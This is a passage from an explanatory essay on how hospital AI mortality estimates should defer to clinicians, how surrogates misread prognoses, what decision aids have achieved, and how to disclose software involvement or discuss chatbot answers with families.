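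The combination was most useful for saving effort. Suppose a hospital refers patients with at least a 30% risk of death, and that "I would not be surprised" doubles the odds of death while "I would be surprised" halves them. The doctor's answer could then change the decision only for patients whose predicted risk is between about 18% and 46%. A patient at 5% would rise only to about 10%, still well below the threshold, so there is no reason to ask the doctor. In Haimovich and colleagues' simulation of this approach, as few as 5% of patients needed the doctor's answer.

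That figure is specific to referral decisions, where a mistake in either direction does limited harm. It does not mean that doctors' judgment is unnecessary for the other 95% when deciding whether to stop a ventilator.

#### When the model is wrong

Deferring to clinicians is least useful when they make the same mistakes as the model. Bao and colleagues also asked three intensive care clinicians to predict deaths in 72 cases, chosen to include many that the AI got wrong. The AI was wrong about 90-day survival in 33 cases, and in 20 of those at least two of the three clinicians were wrong too. A rule that deferred exactly those 33 cases to the clinicians' majority vote would have corrected only 13.

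The clinicians worked from records and never met the patients, so they could not notice anything at the bedside. Some shared errors were probably bad luck.

It also matters which clinician the system leaves the judgment to. In *Nurses and Physicians in a Medical Admission Unit Can Accurately Predict Mortality*, a 2014 study, patients whom nurses considered high-risk died more often than their scores alone predicted, especially if the scores were high. Physicians' estimates did not show this pattern. A system that always defers to the physician could therefore overlook a nurse with more to add.

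### What a missing estimate costs

Simulations of deferral usually assume that clinicians who see no estimate decide as they would without the software. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this with 259 clinicians, who decided how to treat written cases of acute respiratory failure. Each clinician handled three cases without AI and then six more with it. In those six, 125 randomly chosen clinicians saw all the AI's predictions. The other 134 used a system that withheld the wrong predictions, along with a few correct ones, and displayed the message "the model defers to you" instead.

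The table covers only the conditions where the system had marked its prediction for withholding.

| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions prevented the extra unneeded treatments, but clinicians missed needed treatments as often as when they saw predictions that were mostly wrong. They seem to have taken "defers to you" as a hint that the patient did not have the condition, although they had all ticked a box confirming that it did not mean this. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness could explain part of the difference between them and the later cases. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used decision-support software and by only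 2 among those who had. This suggests that practice may help, but the comparison was exploratory.

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with prognosis. If a hospital normally displays high risks of death, a doctor could easily take a blank space to mean that the patient is safe.

A missing score can also keep a patient off the list for a goals-of-care conversation. In the *Journal of General Internal Medicine*, Piscitello, Schell and Schenker studied an academic hospital that used a model to target these conversations. They compared 3,643 inpatients whose predicted risk of dying within 90 days was above 30% with 10,067 who had no score because the model lacked data. After the researchers matched patients on severity of illness, those with a high score had 2.1 times the odds of a documented conversation. If 20% of patients without a score had one, about 34% of similar patients with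 a high score would too.

The patients without scores were younger (median age 60, compared with 72), more often non-White (29%, compared with 13%) and more often on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes (22%, compared with 9%). Matching may have missed some differences in how ill the two groups were, and part of the gap in care exists because the program worked for the patients it reached. Even so, missing data had led to unequal care. One person quoted in *Health Care Professionals' Experience of Using AI*, a systematic review, raised the same concern: "About 20% of our population does not have data."

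A hospital can reduce this harm by assigning someone to assess every patient for whom the system defers. The surprise question would be a quick way to start. According to *The Surprise Question and clinician-predicted prognosis*, which pooled 56 studies, the question correctly identifies about 69% of patients who die and about 69% of those who live. That accuracy is mediocre, but a list based only on scores leaves out every patient who doesn't have a score.

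### Four ways to hold back

#### No number

Hiding the estimate completely makes most sense when an essential input is missing or wrong, because even a cautious reader could do little with the result. Jabbour and colleagues tested withholding estimates in diagnosis, and their results support telling clinicians why an estimate is missing. The system can also list a patient without showing the number, as the Pennsylvania clinics' weekly lists apparently did, but no trial has compared the same list with and without the numbers.

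#### A number on request

If doctors have to click to see the estimate, they can examine the patient first, and those who don't need it aren't interrupted. But they can also click before forming their own view. Johnson, Cottingham and colleagues' *From Algorithm to Action* reports that the 25 hospital doctors interviewed trusted a mortality score more when it matched their own assessment, so a doctor might request the estimate to support a decision she has already made, and dismiss it if it doesn't.

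None of the studies here compared showing estimates on request with showing them automatically. In the Pakistani chatbot trial, doctors could choose whether to consult ChatGPT, and flawed advice still lowered their scores, so making advice optional is not enough protection. A hospital that shows estimates only on request could log when doctors open them and whether they had already written a plan.

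#### A number after the clinician's own

Asking for the clinician's estimate first may weaken anchoring without eliminating it, though no trial reviewed here has randomized the order. It would also create the records needed for learning to defer. Getting clinicians to answer can be difficult, however. The Dutch researchers obtained predictions for most of their intensive care patients, but in Haimovich and colleagues' emergency department, doctors answered a single yes-or-no question for only 37.6% of eligible patients.

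A hospital could ask doctors for an independent estimate for one randomly chosen patient in ten. With 10,000 admissions a year, that would yield up to 1,000 estimates without adding work at every admission. Random selection would also stop busy doctors from answering only for the easy cases.

#### A flag for unfamiliar patients

Software can measure how much a patient's data differ from those of the most similar patients in the training set, and display a flag if the difference is unusually large. The flag can replace the estimate or appear beside it. A similar warning by Hussain and colleagues did not change most cancer doctors' choices, but a flag that appears before the doctor chooses might work better.

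Detecting unfamiliar or misleading data is also difficult. When Bao and colleagues replaced the decisive test results with normal findings, their system's confidence usually fell, and it kept its diagnosis in only 4.2% of cases instead of about half. But about 16% of the diagnoses it kept were wrong. A distance measure can use only what staff have recorded. If nobody recorded a patient's sedative, his data will look like those of an ordinary unresponsive patient, and the system will not flag him.

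For the woman with the muscle disease, the display might read: "No estimate is available because the training data included only four patients with this disease. This does not mean that her risk is low or high." In the study by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians confirmed a similar explanation and still missed more treatments, so before a hospital relies on that last sentence, it should test whether doctors act on it.

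## How should an estimate reach patients and families?

Hospitals design displays like these for doctors. The daughter who has to decide for the woman on the ventilator will probably never see the screen. She will hear the estimate from a doctor and weigh it against what she knows about her mother. The number can change both when the doctor relays it and when the daughter interprets it.

### How surrogates hear a prognosis

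GeriPal describes an experiment in which Zier and colleagues gave 80 surrogates of intensive care patients a series of statements about an invented patient. The surrogates marked the chance of survival they thought each statement conveyed. Most read "90% chance of surviving" as about 90%. But the median answer for "5% chance of surviving" was 15%, and a quarter of the surrogates put it at 40% or more. Carelessness alone can't explain this, because it would have lowered the answers to the 90% statement too.

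White, Ernecoff and colleagues (2016), in *Prevalence of and Factors Related to Discordance About Prognosis*, studied surrogates making real decisions. On the patient's fifth day on a ventilator, the doctor estimated the chance of survival to hospital discharge. Within an hour, the surrogate gave their own estimate and guessed what the doctor had said. The guess lets us separate two causes of disagreement. Suppose the doctor says 40%, the daughter thinks the doctor said 60%, and her own estimate is 80%. Half of the 40-point gap is misunderstanding, and the other half is a difference of belief that would remain even if she had understood the doctor correctly.

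Surrogates' and doctors' estimates differed by at least 20 percentage points for 122 of 229 surrogates (53%). Most of these surrogates were more hopeful than the doctor, but 24 were more pessimistic. Of the 110 with complete answers, 65 had both misunderstood the doctor's estimate and disagreed with it, 38 had only misunderstood it, and 7 had only disagreed with it. The researchers counted even a one-point difference as a misunderstanding, so these figures show that both causes are common but not how much each contributes.

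The researchers also interviewed 71 of the more hopeful surrogates. Thirty-four said hope would help the patient or protect the surrogate, 24 believed the patient had strengths the doctor didn't know about, and 19 mentioned religious belief. "I'm told to always think positive," one said. A surrogate who thinks hope helps may say 80% partly out of loyalty, so explaining the statistics more clearly won't necessarily lower her estimate.

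*A Multicenter Study of the Causes and Consequences of Optimistic Expectations* (White, Carson and colleagues, 2019) found a similar pattern among the surrogates of 275 patients in 12 intensive care units. In 109 of the 245 cases with complete estimates, the surrogate's estimate of the chance of survival was at least 20 percentage points higher than the doctor's. In those cases, the surrogates' estimates averaged 86% and the doctors' averaged 48%.

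The study's counts imply that 45 of those 109 patients died in hospital and 59% survived. So the surrogates were about 27 points too optimistic, and the doctors were about 11 points too pessimistic. Some of the doctors' error is to be expected, because selecting cases where the doctor was more pessimistic than the surrogate tends to select cases where the doctor was too pessimistic. Still, when a relative is more hopeful than the doctor, the doctor shouldn't assume that the whole gap is the relative's mistake.

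Among patients who died, those with much more hopeful surrogates spent 56% longer in intensive care, and about 6.5 more days passed before doctors withdrew life support. Hope may have prolonged treatment, or these patients' conditions may have been harder to assess, giving families more reason to hope and doctors more reason to continue.

Doctors can add to the misunderstanding by being vague. In *Effect of Intensivist Communication in a Simulated Setting on Interpretation of Prognosis*, 302 relatives of people with severe lung disease watched videos of a doctor who expected a patient to die. When asked what was most likely to happen, the doctor answered directly in one video and indirectly in others. Relatives who saw the indirect answers thought the doctor was more optimistic than relatives who saw the direct answer did.

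Asking relatives whether they have understood is a poor check. *Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Life-Sustaining Treatment Communication*, a 2025 survey, found that 88% of 325 surrogates rated their own understanding as good or excellent, while 76% of 351 physicians rated surrogates' understanding as fair or worse. A doctor would learn more by asking a relative, as researchers have, what she thinks the doctor expects. The doctor can then explain again if her answer is wrong, or ask why if she answers correctly but still disagrees.

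### What decision aids have changed

A decision aid could help by giving every family the same information in a form they can revisit. Cox, White and colleagues tested one in *Effects of a Personalized Web-Based Decision Aid for Surrogate Decision Makers* (2019), a randomized trial with 277 patients on prolonged ventilation and 416 surrogates at five American hospitals. The aid, a website, gave surrogates a personalized estimate of the patient's prognosis, explained the options and helped them set out the patient's values before a family meeting. The control group had a family meeting with the usual information.

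The website did not bring surrogates' estimates noticeably closer to the clinicians'. Afterwards, surrogates who had used it put the chance of surviving a year at a median of 86%, compared with 92.5% in the control group. The prediction model's median was 56% and the physicians' was 50%. Judging by the confidence interval, the website is unlikely to have changed the gap between surrogates and clinicians by more than about 8 points. Surrogates who used it felt slightly less conflict about the decision, but the groups did not differ in surrogates' distress, patients' length of stay or deaths within six months.

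In the website group, 43% of surrogates favored more aggressive treatment than they said the patient would want. The website also recommended a treatment based on the values surrogates entered, but families disregarded that recommendation in more than half of cases, according to Relias Media's *Unexpected Findings on Web-Based Tool for ICU Surrogates*.

Doctors should be careful when they compare an estimate with a limit that the patient set. The woman on the ventilator said she would accept weeks of intensive care for a 20% chance of survival. If the doctor says that her chance is 12%, her daughter may still ask to continue. She may agree with the limit but believe that the true chance is 40%, in which case she thinks she is following her mother's wishes. Or she may accept the 12% but be unable to bear the decision to stop. White, Carson and colleagues cite an experiment in which a quarter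 of surrogates were unwilling to withdraw life support even when the doctor put the chance of survival below 1%. The doctor needs to know the daughter's reason before repeating the number.

In *Decision-Making in the ICU*, a commentary on the website trial, palliative care doctor Rosielle (2019) concludes that a lack of good information is not the problem with these decisions. SUPPORT also gave people better prognostic information and failed, which fits that view. But the same clinicians may have treated patients in both groups of the website trial and carried over what they learned, which would have hidden some of the effect. The trial is stronger evidence against relying on a website than against informing families.

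Decision aids seem to do more when families have time and staff follow up. *Enhancing shared and surrogate decision making for people living with dementia*, a review, summarizes a trial with 302 pairs of nursing home residents with advanced dementia and their family decision-makers. Families in the intervention group watched an 18-minute video about goals of care and then met the care team. After three months, they agreed with staff about goals no more often than the control group. But by nine months or the resident's death, 88% felt that they and staff agreed, compared with 71% in the control group. These percentages reflect families' impressions of agreement, and the meeting may have mattered more than the video.

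#### Heart pumps

The largest change in treatment occurred in a trial in which most patients could decide for themselves. *Effectiveness of an Intervention Supporting Shared Decision Making for Destination Therapy* (Allen, McIlvennan and colleagues, 2018) studied 248 people considering a left ventricular assist device, an implanted pump that supports a failing heart. The pump would be permanent because these patients could not have a transplant. Six American hospital programs trained their staff in shared decision-making and then, at randomly chosen times, switched from their usual materials to a video and a pamphlet.

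Average scores on a ten-question test rose from 59% to 70% with the new materials and from 60% to 65% with the old ones. The advantage had disappeared a month later, when the two groups scored 66% and 68%.

Treatment changed much more. After adjustment, 54% of patients in the intervention period had a pump within six months, compared with 80% in the control period. One might conclude that well-informed patients turned the pump down, but the other results make that doubtful:

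- Only about 8% of patients who answered the one-month survey in the intervention period said they had decided against a pump, compared with 1% in the control period.
- Medical teams judged 24% of patients ineligible in the intervention period and 8% in the control period. That difference is about half the size of the unadjusted fall in implants.
- Patients in the intervention period were less severely ill, and they already leaned somewhat further from aggressive treatment before they saw the new materials.

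The training may have made staff more willing to say that a pump was a bad idea, which could be a benefit but is different from patients changing their choices. Patients' stated values matched the choice they reported at one month more closely than in the control period, but they didn't match the treatment patients received any more closely.

#### Brain injury

Decision aids for severe brain injury are at an earlier stage. Muehlschlegel and colleagues developed a paper-based one with surrogates and physicians, and *Goals-of-care decision aid for critically ill patients with TBI* (2020) reports an early analysis of 16 surrogates of 12 patients. That sample was enough to check whether families would use the aid during a crisis, but not whether it changed their decisions.

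The team has since built a web version with videos, which relatives can share when they live far away. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Pilot Trial of a Web-Based Decision Aid and Communication Tool* compares this version with usual care at three hospitals. It too mainly tests feasibility, though the researchers are also exploring effects on decisions, distress and costs. Tundra Space's *Feasibility of a Digital Goals-of-Care Decision Aid for Clinicians and Families*, a copy of the registry entry, lists the pilot as completed.

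*Protocol for a randomized trial of a scalable, interactive tool* describes a plan for a larger trial of 370 critically ill patients at seven American hospitals. Surrogates will use a digital tool during the hospital stay, and the team will schedule family meetings at set intervals and prepare both sides for them. The design follows the lesson of the 2019 trial by not relying on the tool alone. The trial will measure whether care centres on the patient, the use of hospital resources, and surrogates' psychological symptoms.

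#### Machine-learning estimates

None of these completed trials gave families a machine-learning estimate. The closest test is another heart-pump project, which the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) funds and describes in *A Multi-Site Trial to Test Benefits of Adding a Personalized Risk Calculator*. Researchers planned to randomize patients at six clinics to standard decision support or to a version with a personal risk estimate that AHRQ describes as AI-based. AHRQ's project summary gives an end date of July 2026 and no results. Trials like these do not yet show whether families understand or use such an estimate differently from one produced by a doctor or an older formula.

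### Whether to hear the number

Doctors who have thought about giving patients AI survival estimates tend to say that patients should choose whether to hear them. Postill, Dent and colleagues (2025), in *Perspectives of family medicine residents on artificial intelligence for survival estimation*, interviewed 18 Canadian doctors in training. One said it "has to be the patient's choice if they wanted to know". Another feared that knowing how long was left would spoil a patient's remaining time with family. But others thought a firm date would help patients, relatives and doctors accept the coming death and plan for it.

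The interviewers had asked about a hypothetical tool that could accurately predict how many weeks a patient had left. No such tool exists, and some of the interviewees' hopes and fears were about its certainty. Telling a patient that 30 of 100 similar people will be alive in six months doesn't give them a date to dread or plan around.

For *Multidisciplinary clinician perceptions on utility of a machine learning tool (ALERT)*, Krishnamurthy, Besculides and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 American cancer clinicians about a model that predicts death within six months. Several thought an objective figure would make hard conversations easier. One oncologist wanted patient-specific data to help explain to families why it was reasonable not to offer chemotherapy. A social worker said that many of her Chinese immigrant patients wanted a number so they could see relatives and prepare a proper funeral.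 Another oncologist did not want to "disturb the peace" of patients who were growing tired and calm near the end.

However, an objective figure could ease the conversation for the wrong reason. If a doctor justifies refusing chemotherapy by citing a computer's estimate, the family may find it harder to argue, even when they have good reason to.

None of the 37 people in these two studies was interviewed as a patient or relative. *Patients' and physicians' beliefs and attitudes towards integrating personalized risk estimates* (Kostick-Quenet, Lang and colleagues, 2024) included patients and caregivers among its 40 interviews about heart pumps. All the groups were positive about personal estimates overall. Patients and caregivers thought an estimate could help them prepare, but like the clinicians, they worried about its accuracy, bad reactions and relying on it too much.

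The direct evidence from patients is otherwise mostly about less urgent decisions. *Systematic review to understand users perspectives on AI-enabled decision aids* (Hassan, Slight and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that gave people with multiple sclerosis a long-term prognosis. Of those surveyed, 95% would recommend it and 54% would have liked it earlier. In another of the review's 26 studies, family doctors feared that risk estimates would make high-risk patients anxious, and that such patients might prefer not to know. The doctors' concern is compatible with the survey results. In Nahm and colleagues' trial of survival scenarios, most patients found the explanation helpful and many also found it upsetting, even though all of them had agreed to hear numbers.

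It is sensible to ask first whether people want numbers. A doctor could say, "Some people want numbers, and others would rather hear in general terms what we expect. Which would help you?" A stroke decision aid takes a similar approach. *Development and usability testing of Understanding Stroke* reports that focus groups, which included stroke survivors and relatives, recommended making the numerical prognosis optional because it might cause distress.

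Surrogates need some idea of the prognosis to decide for someone else, so a daughter who doesn't want a percentage should still hear that the team fears her mother will die even with treatment. If her brother does want the percentage, the doctor can give it to him separately. A patient who can still decide for herself has more freedom to refuse the information altogether, or to ask the doctor to discuss it with a relative.

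Postill and colleagues suggest that clinicians should run the model when it is useful, instead of having it run automatically for everyone. That would protect patients from unwanted predictions, but it would also lose the main strength of the Pennsylvania prompts, which identified patients whom clinicians had not thought to talk to. A hospital can keep the automatic calculation and still let patients decline the result. It should then make sure that patients don't see a score in their online records before anyone has asked whether they want it.

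### How much a clinician should interpret the number

One view is that a clinician should pass the estimate on with as little change as possible. The doctor may be too pessimistic or too hopeful, and the video experiment suggests that softening an answer makes families more optimistic than the doctor intends. Staff may also soften it in different ways. *Shared Decision-Making for Patients with Stroke in Neurocritical Care* summarizes an interview study of 52 surrogates of patients with bleeding in the brain, which found that conflicting prognoses caused distress and frustration. A shared number could prevent some of this distress. A social worker in Krishnamurthy and colleagues' study wanted everyone on the team to be "saying the same thing".

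A nurse practitioner interviewed by the same researchers took the opposing view, that the machine should supply only the number and clinicians should add their own judgment and make a recommendation. The number leaves out whatever the doctor has seen at the bedside, and a family can't be expected to know what a model trained on other patients has missed.

Others think families mostly need something other than numbers. In *Divergent Views on Prognosis Between Doctors and Surrogate Decision Makers*, Azoulay and colleagues advise clinicians to respond to the surrogate's emotions, ask about the patient's values, explain uncertainty and coordinate the team's message. They write that listening is at least as important as talking. Smith, writing for GeriPal, disagrees with researchers who treat surrogates' optimism as a bias to overcome. He thinks hope helps people cope with a dreaded event, and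 that undermining it could damage their relationship with the doctors. He would support that hope while preparing them with realistic information.

Smith's advice is humane, but supporting the daughter's hope can harm her mother if it leads to another week on a ventilator that the mother would have refused. Doctors can reduce this risk by accepting the hope without changing the estimate: "I hope so too, and I'm worried that she may not survive."

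Some evidence suggests that better conversations help the people who most need them. In *Shared Decision-Making Communication and Prognostic Misunderstanding in the ICU*, a study of 137 family meetings, doctors' use of shared decision-making was associated with less misunderstanding among surrogates who had seriously misunderstood the prognosis beforehand, but not among surrogates overall. Because this result comes from a subgroup of an observational study, it is tentative and worth testing in a trial.

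A doctor can reconcile the two views about the number by giving both the estimate and her own interpretation, and keeping them separate. She might tell the daughter, "Of 100 patients like your mother, the records suggest that about 30 leave hospital alive and 70 die. I think her chance is lower, perhaps 20%, because the records include few people with her muscle disease." If the doctor gave only her own 20%, the daughter would not know to ask why it differed from the estimate. She might also lose trust in the team if a second doctor, reading from the same screen, told her 30%.

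If the doctors disagree among themselves, they should explain that too. If they agree on 30%, that is reassuring only if they didn't all get that figure from the same software. For patients with months to plan, the doctor could turn the estimate into best, typical and worst cases. *The Effect of Prognostic Communication on Patient Outcomes in Palliative Cancer Care* cites a study in which patients expected this format to be more reassuring than a median survival time.

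### Telling families that software was involved

Separating the two estimates requires disclosing that one of them came from software. None of the trials above compared families who knew this with families who did not, so the case for disclosure rests mainly on argument.

The best reason to tell families where an estimate came from is that they may be able to correct it. Many hopeful surrogates believe that the patient has strengths the doctor doesn't know about. For example, an old note may describe a woman as frail even though she swam every morning until last week. A daughter who knows that the estimate came from hospital records can mention the swimming, and the doctor can check whether the note affected the result. She has less reason to mention it if she thinks 30% is just the doctor's opinion. Families who find out the source later may also wonder what else the team left out.

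Telling patients and families that an estimate came from a computer could backfire. Some people will give it too much authority, and others will dismiss it because the computer has never met the patient. The doctor may also be unable to answer follow-up questions. The residents Postill and colleagues interviewed were uneasy about explaining AI to patients, and often assumed that all AI worked like ChatGPT. One resident thought doctors should ask patients before putting their data into such a tool.

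How much a doctor says about the software should depend on what it did. If its estimate influenced the doctor's prognosis or recommendation, the family should know, and two sentences would usually be enough: "A computer program compared your mother's records with those of earlier patients. It doesn't know everything we know about her." If the software only put the patient on a list for a goals-of-care conversation, opening with "a computer flagged your mother as likely to die" would be needlessly frightening. The doctor could say that the hospital uses software to help decide whom to approach, and explain more if the family asks.

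The US National Academies scheduled a webinar series, *AI and Human Connection in Serious Illness Care*, for October 2026. The organizers planned to discuss transparency and other ethical guardrails, but not to issue recommendations.

### When families ask a chatbot

Families can also type a patient's age and diagnoses into a chatbot and ask whether the patient will live. The studies above did not follow families who did this, so the nearest evidence comes from researchers who asked chatbots such questions themselves.

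Kuo and colleagues' test of ChatGPT gives reason for caution. Even with patients' admission data, ChatGPT overstated the risk of death for many survivors, and its percentages changed with the prompt. A relative would usually know much less, and might not realize that a sedative is making her mother unresponsive. Newer models may be better calibrated, but they still can't account for information they aren't given.

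An error in either direction could harm a family. A falsely grim answer might lead the daughter to give up on treatment her mother would have wanted. A falsely hopeful one might convince her that the doctors are hiding something. Even an accurate answer to her question may not apply to her mother, because a figure for "pneumonia on a ventilator" leaves out the kidney failure and the muscle disease.

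Chatbots could still help families in other ways. Postill and colleagues suggest using one to help patients understand their illness. A relative who has asked a chatbot what dialysis involves, or how a time-limited trial works, may come to the meeting with better questions. A hospital that provides its own chatbot could let it explain these things and leave individual survival estimates to the team. The organizers of the National Academies series planned to examine hospitals' responsibilities when they give patients direct access to AI tools, including responsibility for accuracy and follow-up.

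Doctors can't stop families from looking up survival estimates, and a doctor who avoids every question about survival gives them more reason to. It would be better to ask, without reproach, "Have you looked this up anywhere, and what did you find?" If a relative shows the doctor the question she asked a chatbot and the answer she got, they can go through what the answer left out. The doctor should also check anything in the answer that the team has not considered.
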